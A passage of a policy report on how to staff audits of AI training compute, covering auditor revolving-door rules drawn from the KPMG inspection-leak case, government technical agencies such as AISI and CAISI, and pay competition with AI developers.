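*The revolving door between large audit firms and the PCAOB* (Hendricks, Landsman and Peña-Romera, 2022) examines inspectors who left the PCAOB, the American body that inspects the work of audit firms, to work for those firms. An earlier version of the study, described in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires*, used LinkedIn profiles to identify 104 people who had moved from inspection roles to senior jobs at the 11 largest firms, and compared these moves with the results of 2,361 inspections.

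Firms tended to hire inspectors after doing badly in an inspection. A firm with about 16 deficiencies, compared with nine for a typical firm, hired about two inspectors over the next 18 months instead of the usual one. Inspection results improved in the year after the new person arrived, not in the same year. The researchers reasoned that leaked inspection plans would help at once, while better methods would take time to spread through a firm. Firms that hired people from the body that writes American accounting standards showed no similar improvement.

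A firm that has just had an unusually bad year is likely to improve whoever it hires, so the new staff may not account for all of the improvement. Former inspectors might also teach a firm to pass inspections without making its audits better. *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (George Mason University, 2024) summarises a study by Krishnan, Krishnan and Maex that looked at results outside the inspections. Clients of firms that had hired former PCAOB staff had to correct their published accounts less often. Among clients more prone to misstatement, the firms' opinions on internal controls were also more accurate. People in the profession told the researchers that PCAOB staff see the methods of many different firms, while a partner who has spent a whole career at one firm may know only its methods and a few clients.

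A compute auditor who had worked with several developers would have similarly broad experience, and a developer that hired that auditor might keep better records. But the PCAOB studies measure what happens after an inspector leaves and do not show how strict the inspector was beforehand.

### How KPMG obtained the inspection lists

The PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013, and the firm badly wanted better results. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of the firm. Before leaving the PCAOB, Sweet copied confidential files to a personal hard drive, including the list of KPMG audits it planned to inspect that year and its criteria for choosing them. Within days of his arrival, senior partners asked him for the list. KPMG admitted the main facts in a settlement with the SEC, *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019).

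The 2015 list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked most of the audit files. The firm then hired Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB inspector and a friend of Sweet's. She had sent him confidential documents before she left the PCAOB. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and had just missed a promotion, called Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients due for inspection. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) alleges that Wada leaked information while looking for a job at KPMG.

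This time KPMG got the list early enough to use it. The firm had issued its audit reports but had 45 days to assemble the final files, and staff used the time to review and revise the files for seven banks. In the inspection that followed, the PCAOB did not criticize how KPMG had checked the banks' general allowances for bad loans, an area where the firm had often done poorly. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in this area in six of them.

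In February 2017 Wada passed on what appeared to be the full list for that year. One senior partner called it "information that's too good not to use". But another partner became suspicious when she was warned about a coming inspection. Her concerns reached the firm's management, and KPMG reported the matter to the PCAOB.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in a settlement that also covered cheating on internal training exams. Courts convicted six people but later vacated all the convictions, the last in March 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024). Prosecutors had concluded that inspection plans were not the kind of property the fraud law protects. The six still lost the right to practise before the SEC.

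A cooling-off period, a set time that must pass before someone may change sides, would have stopped only part of this scheme. Under a 12-month ban, neither Sweet nor Holder could have been at KPMG when Wada called in March 2016, but both could have been there in February 2017. A 24-month ban would have kept them out on both occasions. Neither ban would have applied to Wada, who was still a PCAOB employee, so he could still have called someone else at the firm.

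Compute audits could instead make a leaked list less useful. If auditors chose their sample of chips and jobs on the day they arrived, there would be no list to steal beforehand. A regulator could also require developers to lock their logs as soon as a run finished. KPMG adopted a similar rule after the scandal and now locks its electronic files within two business days of issuing a report.

### Rules for people who change sides

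Brundage and colleagues propose different rules for different roles. A lead auditor, who directs the audit and is responsible for its conclusion, should not directly own shares in the company under audit and should disclose indirect conflicts. Others on the team may own shares but should disclose them. They also propose cooling-off periods for moves in either direction between AI companies and auditors, but don't set a length. If a long period would exclude too many people, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a very specific technical task while someone else leads the audit.

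Brundage and colleagues make these concessions because they think that excluding every expert with shares could leave too few qualified auditors. Some members of the group work for METR, Apollo Research or AVERI, which might want to hire such experts, so they have an interest in rules that allow it. But the worry is reasonable for compute auditing, since under the earlier headcount the whole profession might include only three or four cluster engineers.

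A narrow task can still decide the result of a compute audit. If the former employee's only job is to say whether 40% utilisation is plausible, the answer may determine whether the American laws apply to the run. The lead auditor might also lead in name only, while a subcontractor does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. Having to sign would give the lead auditor a good reason to check the utilisation figure against the speed of training, which does not require a specialist.

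California's AB 1405 is stricter about recent employees. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars an audit firm from assigning someone to audit a company if that person worked there in the previous 12 months and had a material role in the subject of the audit, with no exception for narrow tasks. If the law covered a former employer's compute audit, a recent training engineer probably could not work on it, even as a subcontractor, but someone from an unrelated department could start at once. Licensed accounting firms count as meeting these independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, so the 12-month rule may not bind them directly.

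The law is more lenient about auditors who leave for a developer. A draft in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version only forbids them to seek, negotiate or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, so they could apply for one as soon as they finish.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law that created the PCAOB in 2002, restricts moves from accounting firms to the companies they audit. A firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the new audit began. Because the firm would lose the client, it has a reason to discourage such moves. The rule doesn't cover moves into junior jobs.

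| Rule | Direction of the move | Who it covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405, final version | Developer to auditor | Staff with a material role in the subject of the audit | The person cannot audit the former employer for 12 months |
| AB 1405, earlier draft | Both | Auditors and the client's former employees | 12-month bans in both directions |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Auditor to client | Chief executive and top finance officers | The firm cannot audit the client if the person worked on its audit in the previous year |

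A direct copy of the Sarbanes-Oxley rule would not cover a developer's head of training infrastructure, who has more influence over the reported compute total than the finance chief does. A rule for compute audits would have to include that job too.

Cooling-off periods can also leave some ways of helping a new employer unrestricted. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* reports that former senior SEC officials may not appear before the agency for their new firm's clients for one year, but can still advise colleagues behind the scenes. A former compute auditor could likewise coach a developer through an audit without meeting the auditors.

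### What a 12-month or 24-month ban would cost

The amount of work a ban rules out for an auditor depends mainly on whether it covers one company or the whole industry. In the earlier headcount, there are ten developers and each auditor works 180 days a year. If the work is spread evenly, a ban on auditing only the former employer rules out 18 days of work over 12 months or 36 over 24 months, which colleagues can take over. A ban on auditing any developer rules out all 180 days over 12 months or 360 over 24 months.

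Even a ban that only stopped auditors from auditing their recent employer could leave an audit short of staff if most recruits came from the same company. If three of the profession's four cluster engineers had recently left OpenAI, only one could work on OpenAI's audit. A regulator could reduce this risk by recruiting from several companies.

An industry-wide ban would also let a recruit's knowledge go out of date. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier model as one no more than a year behind the best available. By that standard, an engineer who leaves just after training the world's best model has experience that only just counts as frontier after 12 months, and is a year too old to count after 24. Epoch AI's median projection suggests a similar pace. It has the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP tripling during 2026, so someone who sat out that year would have missed the training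 of two-thirds of the models in the year-end total.

Nobody has measured how quickly the knowledge that a compute auditor needs loses its value, and some of it will last longer than the rest. If the value halves every *h* months, the share left after a ban of *b* months is

share left = 0.5^(*b*/*h*)

The half-lives in the table are assumptions.

| Type of knowledge | Assumed half-life | Left after 12 months | Left after 24 months |
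|---|---|---|---|
| Normal utilisation on the newest chips | 1 year | 50% | 25% |
| How developers organise post-training and distillation | 2 years | 71% | 50% |
| How to find missing jobs and test explanations for failures | 5 years | 87% | 76% |

After a 24-month ban, an engineer's knowledge of what utilisation is normal would be out of date, but they would keep most of their skill at finding missing compute jobs. They could regain some of the lost knowledge by auditing other developers if the ban covered only one company.

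Losing recruits during a ban could be worse than their knowledge going out of date. People need an income while they wait, and some will stay in the job they find. Suppose eight engineers want to become auditors and half of those still waiting give up each year. Four remain after a 12-month ban and two after a 24-month ban. If their knowledge has a five-year half-life, the four are as useful as about 3.5 fully up-to-date engineers and the two as about 1.5, so most of the loss comes from people giving up.

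Bans on joining a developer after an audit would also discourage recruits. In the headcount model, each auditor takes part in about three annual reviews and five audits of training runs a year, which could involve three to eight of the ten developers. Banning auditors from working for any developer they had audited in the past 12 months would close off much of the industry, and a 24-month ban might cover all ten companies. deHaan and colleagues note that if the SEC closed its revolving door, it would probably have to pay more or find it harder to attract the best lawyers. George Mason University's article instead suggests fixed-term exchanges with firm safeguards, such as an SEC programme that takes in experienced accountants. An engineer who expected to return to a developer after such an exchange would still have to stay away from its audits.

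Waiting helps with some conflicts much more than others. Friendships may weaken and secrets go out of date, but an engineer who cannot sell shares may still own them after 24 months, and will always have written the same code. SEC independence rules address past work by barring a company's former employee from helping to audit its accounts for any period in which he or she worked there. Under a similar rule for compute, an engineer who left in June could never audit a run from May but could audit one that began in August. Adding AB 1405's 12-month wait would further protect against loyalty with little downside, since the engineer could spend that year auditing other developers.

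## Government technical agencies

Government agencies employ people who test AI models, calibrate measuring instruments and run some of the world's largest computers. They don't depend on developers' fees, and some are used to handling secrets. None of the agencies below publicly lists checking a developer's compute total among its tasks, although the EU AI Office has a legal reason to check. Political interference is also a serious risk, and in 2026 it affected the American agency that tests AI models.

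### Agencies that test AI models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, according to AI Directory, and some of them came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its budget at about £66 million a year. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The research areas listed on AISI's website include how much models help with cyberattacks and whether they can evade human control. This work is AI evaluation, so its staff would have to learn to read purchase records and scheduler logs to audit training compute. AISI also has no regulatory powers, so a developer could refuse to hand over its logs.

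The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October the government had renamed it CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, assesses foreign systems and helps write voluntary standards.

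CAISI has less than a third as many staff as AISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If that comparison counts only AISI's 100 or so technical staff, CAISI has about 30 people. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It nevertheless has a good technical reputation. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

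The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists. The Commission can request further information if it doubts a provider's compute figure. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act's 2024 text lets these evaluators see the model and its source code, but gives no explicit power to enter a data center. They could ask for scheduler logs but might have no way to count the chips.

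### Measurement institutes and supercomputing laboratories

National measurement institutes maintain a country's standards for quantities such as mass, time and electrical power. NIST has roughly 3,000 staff, Germany's PTB about 2,000 and Britain's National Physical Laboratory about 1,000. Few of them work on AI. NIST divides its AI work between CAISI and its Information Technology Laboratory (NIST, 2026).

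Their most useful skill for a compute audit is working out how uncertain a measured number is. When a total comes from multiplying several inputs with independent errors, the usual formula is

relative uncertainty of C = √(u_N² + u_H² + u_U² + u_L²)

where each *u* is the relative uncertainty of one input: the number of chips, peak speed, utilisation and length of the run. Suppose these are 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 1% for the invented run in the first section. The combined uncertainty is 5.2%, nearly all of it from utilisation. If the errors follow a bell curve, an estimate of 9.95×10^25 FLOP leaves about a 46% chance that the true total is above 10^26. An auditor who wanted to be 95% confident that a run was below 10^26 would need an estimate under about 9.2×10^25.

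The auditor can use the same calculation to decide where to look for better evidence. Reducing the uncertainty in utilisation from 5% to 1% would raise that limit to about 9.7×10^25, while halving all the other uncertainties would leave it at 9.2×10^25. But the formula assumes honest errors, so it does not protect against a developer that has invented its inputs. Measurement institutes could also calibrate the electricity meters that an auditor uses to check whether a cluster really stopped for maintenance.

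National laboratories have the cluster engineers that the other agencies lack. The US Department of Energy's laboratories run three machines larger than the 16,000-chip cluster in the invented example: Frontier at Oak Ridge (about 38,000 processors), El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore (about 44,000) and Aurora at Argonne (about 64,000). In Germany, the JUPITER computer at the Jülich research centre has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Oak Ridge has roughly 7,000 employees and Lawrence Livermore about 9,000, but only a small fraction of them run or tune supercomputers.

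These engineers already do something similar to an audit when they receive a new machine, running standard tests to check whether it reaches the speed the manufacturer promised. On the best-known test, Linpack, Frontier has reached about 66% of its theoretical peak. Training a language model uses the processors less efficiently. In 2023, researchers at Oak Ridge reported about 32% of peak in performance tests of a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 of Frontier's processors. An engineer who has seen both results would not reject a developer's reported 40% for a training run merely because the same cluster scored 66% on Linpack.

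The three American machines use AMD or Intel processors, so their engineers may know less about the Nvidia chips that most frontier developers use. The laboratories may also have conflicts of interest. Transformer mentions that the Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Engineers who work on joint projects with a developer should not audit that developer.

The table estimates which of the four groups of skills each kind of agency could supply, judging by its current work.

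| Agency | Assurance | Cluster engineering | Machine learning | Information security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Little | Some | Strong | Strong |
| CAISI | Little | Little | Strong | Strong |
| EU AI Office | Some, from enforcement | Little | Some | Some |
| Measurement institutes | Strong on uncertainty | Little | Some | Some |
| Supercomputing laboratories | Little | Strong | Some | Strong |

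### The case for public auditors

Stein and colleagues used the same nine auditing regimes as in their staffing estimate to work out who should audit advanced AI. They divide an audit into writing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Each task can go to a public body, a private auditor appointed by a public body, a private auditor chosen by the audited company, or the company's own staff.

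Nuclear power and radio devices illustrate the earlier finding that public bodies do more of the auditing in critical, concentrated industries. Public bodies judge the evidence on cybersecurity at nuclear power plants because an error could be catastrophic and the information is restricted. Private companies do most of the work for radio devices, since there are many products, the potential harm is low and testing is simpler.

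From these cases, Stein and colleagues derive three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is, given its risk, cost and sensitivity.
2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently, given the number of audits.
3. Choose the kind of auditor that best meets those needs.

For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that concern severe risks and require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit governance and most security practices under public oversight. They do not apply the steps to compute audits, so the answers below are an attempt to do so.

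| Question | Answer for compute audits | Who it favours |
|---|---|---|
| How harmful is an error? | Little harm far from a threshold, but near one it could free a model from safety duties | Depends on the run |
| How uncertain is the method? | The arithmetic is settled, but the list of jobs to count is disputed | Public body to write the rules |
| How costly is checking? | Weeks of work, with access to sites and logs | Public or appointed auditor |
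| How sensitive is the information? | Mostly trade secrets, with some details that would help an attacker | Public or appointed auditor |
| How many audits are there? | About 20 runs a year in the earlier headcount | Public body could cope |
| How rare are the skills? | Rare in agencies and audit firms alike | Neither |

The first step is the least clear. A missed fault in an aircraft can hurt people directly, while a wrong compute total matters because a model that should have been tested might escape testing. A government would rate the audit as critical if it considers such models potentially catastrophic, but not if it sees the threshold as a rough filter.

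Market concentration is also inconclusive. Stein and colleagues measure it with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares, and class the nuclear industry's score of 1,500 as high. Ten AI developers with equal shares would score 1,000. If the three largest instead had 30%, 25% and 20%, those three alone would contribute 1,925.

A public body could reasonably write the counting rules and judge runs close to a threshold, while private auditors it appoints handle the rest. A run that the developer admits took 5×10^26 FLOP hardly needs a government expert. But a run reported at 7×10^25 might really have taken 1.2×10^26, and nobody would know that it was close to the threshold. The public body would therefore have to audit a random sample of the reports that look safely below the threshold.

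Stein and colleagues also argue from how governments do audit to how they should. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether the nine regimes work, and they assume that effective regimes are largely those whose auditors suit the conditions of the industry. Aviation is one of their main examples of heavy public involvement, yet the American regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. The nine cases are good evidence that public auditing is feasible in a concentrated industry, but weaker evidence that it catches more errors.

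### CAISI's disruption in 2026

CAISI's recent history casts doubt on the assumption that a public auditor is more independent than a private one. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director.

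The government also restricted what CAISI could publish. In early May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). White House officials told it to take the announcement down, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented an executive order on AI and cybersecurity.

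Accounts differ on whether the staff also had to stop work. Ball (2026) wrote in *What Should Be Done* that they had "reportedly" been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Mythos, an Anthropic model capable of cyberattacks, and could not even communicate with other agencies. Ball is a former White House staffer, but he does not claim to have seen the order. His essay opens with a disclaimer that it does not express any official or unofficial view of OpenAI, which was calling for a stronger CAISI at the time.

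The sources quoted by Hindustan Times said CAISI was still evaluating models and working with other agencies, and two people told Transformer that the center's testing and research continued. An order may have covered only some of the staff or lasted a short time. The halt to publication is much better documented.

In November, CAISI still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that the government had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. On 16 October, though, the centre and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt to publication may not have covered every report,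 or may have eased.

### Agencies as auditors

If CAISI had been the only compute auditor in 2026, its audits might have continued without a permanent director. The halt to publication would have done limited damage if the law had required CAISI to send its findings to a regulator. A greater danger is that officials who can dismiss the director could also press for findings that suit them. A government agency may also get all of its income from one government, when getting 30% from a single client is a concern for a private audit firm.

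CAISI's mandate would be a problem even without political pressure. NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and assigns it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Hatheway argues that its evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence. The European Commission could hardly rely on such a body to decide whether an American model exceeds the EU threshold. In 1974, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its regulatory work to a separate agency, partly because the commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

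Some people argue that being close to political leaders could bring CAISI more prominence and money, according to ABC News. Transformer makes a similar point about AISI, whose chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI and which appears to have more influence across government than CAISI. Closeness helps an agency get ministers to act on its warnings, but it also makes it easier for ministers to influence an auditor's findings.

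A law could reduce the pressure. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a House bill that would make CAISI permanent and give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million. Permanence would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not by itself stop a president from replacing its director. An agency that audited compute would also need a director with a fixed term and a legal duty to send each finding to the regulator before any other official could change it.

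A second auditor would also help. If Californian and European auditors both examined the same training run and a government pressed one of them to lower its compute total, the discrepancy between the two totals would be visible.

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. AISI relies on developers' cooperation, and developers might show its evaluators less if its auditors were gathering evidence for a regulator. Keeping compute auditors in a separate agency would reduce this risk but make it harder for that agency to borrow AISI's machine learning experts.

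Agencies could also supervise private auditors. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* quotes Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn, who asks what role government testing has if companies also hire their own evaluators. According to Transformer, a draft bill called the Great American AI Act would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license the private firms that audit models. Developers would have to hire a licensed firm but would not have to follow its recommendations. A supervisor needs fewer technical staff than an auditor, but still needs someone who can judge whether a firm's utilisation test was sound.

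### Agencies as lenders of experts

An agency could instead lend specialists to serve as technical experts under a private lead auditor. But agencies may hire too slowly to have anyone to spare. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs are especially hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in industry, FedScoop reported. CAISI's job rules further reduce the number of candidates. A NIST advertisement for a research scientist requires American citizenship, which excludes many of the people who have worked on large training runs.

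Lending engineers would require few new recruits, however, because the supercomputing laboratories already employ them. In the earlier headcount, auditing each of 20 training runs takes 60 person-days. If a quarter of that is cluster engineering, ten laboratory engineers could cover the 300 person-days needed each year by giving 30 days each. Contractors run most of the Department of Energy's laboratories, so the engineers there are not civil servants and the laboratories can hire under their own rules.

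The laboratories may do paid work for outside organisations, but not in direct competition with private companies. They could therefore help while audit firms have no cluster engineers, but might have to withdraw once several firms offered the same service. This would be a reasonable way to start the profession, provided that the firms used the time to train their own staff.

Several existing arrangements could serve as models. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to support AI evaluation at the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, and to do joint research with OpenMined, a nonprofit. The AI Act sets up a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI providers. National authorities can call on these experts, sometimes for a fee. The Act does not require any of them to have experience with scheduler logs, so the Commission would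 have to recruit such people deliberately.

Political decisions can still cut off an audit firm's access to borrowed experts. If CAISI's staff were barred from talking even to other agencies, as Ball reported, they could not have helped a private auditor either. An audit firm would be safer making agreements with two or three laboratories, preferably in different countries, than relying on one agency for engineers.

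### Agencies as a training ground

People could also spend a few years at an agency and then become private auditors. Kratsios wants CAISI to recruit people for "tours of duty", which would suit this route. But the agency would lose them just as they became most useful, and some would go to AI developers instead of audit firms.

The cost depends on how long they stay. Suppose an agency has 12 auditor posts and each recruit needs six months to learn the job:

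- If recruits stay for three years, four leave each year and training takes up 17% of the agency's working time.
- If they stay for 18 months, eight leave each year and training takes up 33%.

With three-year stays, the agency would still have the equivalent of ten trained auditors at work. If two of the four people who left each year joined audit firms and stayed for six years, the firms would eventually have 12 auditors from the agency, close to the 15 in the starting case of the earlier headcount. If the agency measured only staff retention, it would count all four departures as losses, even though two of those people would still be working as auditors.

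Model testing at CAISI or AISI would not give recruits the experience they need to audit training compute. A supercomputing laboratory could teach more of an auditor's work by giving trainees the records of one of its own training runs, with some jobs removed or some hours altered, and asking them to find the errors. The laboratory could check their answers because it would know the true compute total, which an auditor of a commercial developer never knows.

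Governments also have to be willing to employ people with industry experience. An engineer considering leaving Anthropic for a three-year government post would have good reason to hesitate after what happened to Burns. The move would be less risky if the government ruled in writing on conflicts of interest before the engineer resigned, and if the contract protected against dismissal over ties already disclosed.

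## Pay competition with AI developers

An engineer who leaves an AI developer to audit training compute may give up shares worth more each year than their salary. An accountant or a university cluster engineer rarely has such shares and might earn more as an auditor. Most of the people a compute audit needs are in a similar position to these two, so pay is a smaller obstacle than stories about million-dollar salaries suggest. Lower pay could still keep out the few engineers who have worked on the largest training runs.

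### What each group earns

Reports about pay at AI companies mix three measures. Base salary is the fixed cash an employee gets in a year. Equity is shares, or rights to shares, whose value can rise or fall after the company grants them. Total employment cost is everything the employer spends on a person, including bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

The figures for Anthropic's base salaries come from its applications for H-1B visas, which let American companies employ skilled foreigners. Business Insider analysed the applications, and Finance.ua relayed its findings. The Wall Street Journal calculated OpenAI's average equity from financial documents, and Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, reported the result. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* is a job advertisement. For ordinary occupations, the table uses medians from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

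| Group | Base salary | Equity per year | Total employment cost per year | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions verifiers (proxy: US environmental scientists) | $80,060 | Rare | About $114,000 (estimate) | BLS, May 2024 |
| Financial auditors (US accountants and auditors) | $81,680 | Rare | About $117,000 (estimate) | BLS, May 2024 |
| Data-center engineers (proxy: US network and systems administrators) | $96,800 | Varies | About $138,000 (estimate) | BLS, May 2024 |
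| US federal technical staff | Up to $197,200 | None | Not published | General federal pay scale, 2026 |
| UK AISI technical staff | £65,000–£145,000, including an allowance | None | Not published | AISI job advertisements, 2025 |
| METR evaluators | $286,000–$503,000 | None | Not published | METR job advertisement, 2026 |
| Anthropic compute-capacity specialists | $187,574–$300,000 | Not in the filings | Not in the filings | Visa filings, 2026 |
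| Anthropic technical staff | $133,952–$1.38 million | Not in the filings | Not in the filings | Visa filings, 2026 |
| Anthropic, average of all staff | Not given | About $830,000 | About $1.29 million | Stock market filing, July–September 2026, scaled to a year |
| OpenAI, average of all staff | Not given | $1.5 million | Not given | Financial documents, 2025 |

The estimates in the first three rows assume that wages make up 70% of employment costs, roughly the average for American private companies. No official statistics cover emissions verifiers separately. The administrators in the third row include many with no experience of training clusters, and a performance engineer would normally earn far more than they do.

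METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) gives the current range as $285,548 to $503,116. This is probably base salary, because METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, an advertisement with a lower range of $250,000 to $450,000, describes its range that way. It adds that exceptional researchers may get much more. An older METR advertisement offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000, so the bottom of the range has risen by more than half.

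### What Anthropic's cost per employee includes

Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reported that Anthropic spends more than $100,000 per employee per month. The figure comes from a registration document that the company amended on 2 November before selling shares to the public, according to Teknófilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado*. Anthropic recorded personnel costs of $1.711 billion from July to September and had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. About $1.1 billion of the cost was equity. Scaled up to a year, the average per employee is:

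- total: $1.711 billion ÷ 5,300 × 4 ≈ $1.29 million
- equity: $1.1 billion ÷ 5,300 × 4 ≈ $830,000
- everything else: ≈ $461,000

The last amount includes bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes as well as salaries, so the average base salary must be lower. It could well be less than METR pays a senior evaluator.

Even so, the total understates how much equity Anthropic gives its staff. Many employees hold restricted stock units, which become shares once the employee has worked for a set time and Anthropic has listed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that Anthropic had recorded no cost for these units by the end of June because the listing was not yet certain. *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* reports that the listing would trigger a one-off charge of $8.2 billion, with another $24.1 billion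 spread over about two years. The $24.1 billion alone works out to about $2.3 million a year for each current employee.

A still larger figure circulated when Anthropic listed in November. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* valued all outstanding stock options and units at $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million per employee, at a share price of $83. That figure does not subtract what employees must pay to exercise their options, about $1 million each. More importantly, the exercise price averages only $2.91 a share, which suggests that Anthropic granted most of the options when it was worth far less. Someone who joined in November could not expect similar gains, so the $44 million is a poor measure of what an audit firm has to compete with.

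### Which comparison matters

An audit firm has to offer a candidate more than their next best job would. For a financial auditor, that job is usually at another accounting firm. An auditor on the median American salary would earn three and a half times as much at the bottom of METR's pay range. An experienced lead auditor costs more than the median, but accounting firms already pay such people without AI money. Engineers who run university and government clusters would often earn more too.

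The pay of Anthropic's compute-capacity specialists may not extend this argument to engineers inside developers. Their base pay stops at $300,000, barely above the bottom of METR's range, but Finance.ua lists the post with finance, marketing and other departments, so they may plan how much capacity to buy instead of tuning training jobs. A performance engineer is more likely to count as technical staff, whose base pay reaches $1.38 million. The filings do not describe what the best-paid people do, and some may be star researchers or executives.

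Equity adds more to the pay gap than base salary does. The equity averages at OpenAI and Anthropic include managers and operations staff, so large grants can't all go to famous scientists, although a few huge ones could raise the average a lot. If a performance engineer received $350,000 in salary and $500,000 in shares each year, an audit firm paying the top of METR's range would offer $347,000 less.

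A budget for the 15 auditors in the earlier headcount gives a sense of how few salaries this affects. The numbers of people and the salaries are assumptions:

- six assurance specialists at $180,000: $1.08 million
- three information security specialists at $220,000: $0.66 million
- four cluster engineers at $400,000: $1.6 million
- two machine learning specialists at $500,000: $1 million

The total is $4.34 million a year. If the six engineers and machine learning specialists each cost as much as the average Anthropic employee, it would rise to about $9.5 million. So the firm competes with developers for six of its 15 people, and it would overpay the other nine if it based every salary on headlines about AI developers' pay.

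### METR has money but too few people

METR is the best-documented case of an independent organisation competing with AI developers for recruits. It had 35 staff in August, when its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that she would like the team to be many times larger. She said METR could raise the money it needed but was limited by a shortage of talent. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) relayed the interview. METR's president, Chris Painter, said its pay was close to that of the AI companies, but without shares.

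METR's funding had grown very quickly, from $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC, to about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. In October, CNBC still counted fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR then sent six researchers to work inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Sending six to each of ten developers would take 60 researchers, more than METR's entire full-time staff.

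METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, offers some evidence on the other side. It thanks candidates for their "strong interest" and describes hiring researchers from leading PhD programmes and giving permanent jobs to some infrastructure contractors. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* still repeats Barnes's account of struggling to hire. Both accounts could be true if many people apply but few are good enough. METR's *Careers* describes a hiring process that can include programming tests, interviews and a trial of about two days in the office.

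A shortage of talent also doesn't make pay irrelevant. If 50 METR employees each cost as much as Anthropic's average employee, they would cost about $65 million a year, and the $71 million would last 13 months. METR appears to have enough money to hire more people at its advertised salaries, but not to match developers' equity across its staff. Nobody has tested how many more engineers would join if METR matched that equity.

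METR's hiring difficulty is most relevant to compute auditing where it concerns engineers, because an audit firm would want some of the same people. In its advertisement for evaluators, METR asks for people who know computing infrastructure, can debug an unfamiliar system from its logs, and can find performance bottlenecks. An older advertisement for research scientists listed experience in optimising training compute as a bonus.

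METR has little need to recruit assurance specialists, so its experience is much weaker evidence about them. It also looks for judgement about which experiments reveal dangerous behaviour, a skill compute auditors don't need. METR wants to be many times larger than 35 people, so its search is harder than finding the four cluster engineers that compute auditing needs. Vals AI, which tests models on industry tasks, may be a better comparison for speed of growth. CNBC reported that it had grown from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, but didn't say how experienced the recruits were.

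### An affordable total

Even a large force of auditors would cost very little by the standards of the AI industry. If 100 auditors all earned the top of METR's range, their salaries would be

100 × $503,000 = $50.3 million a year

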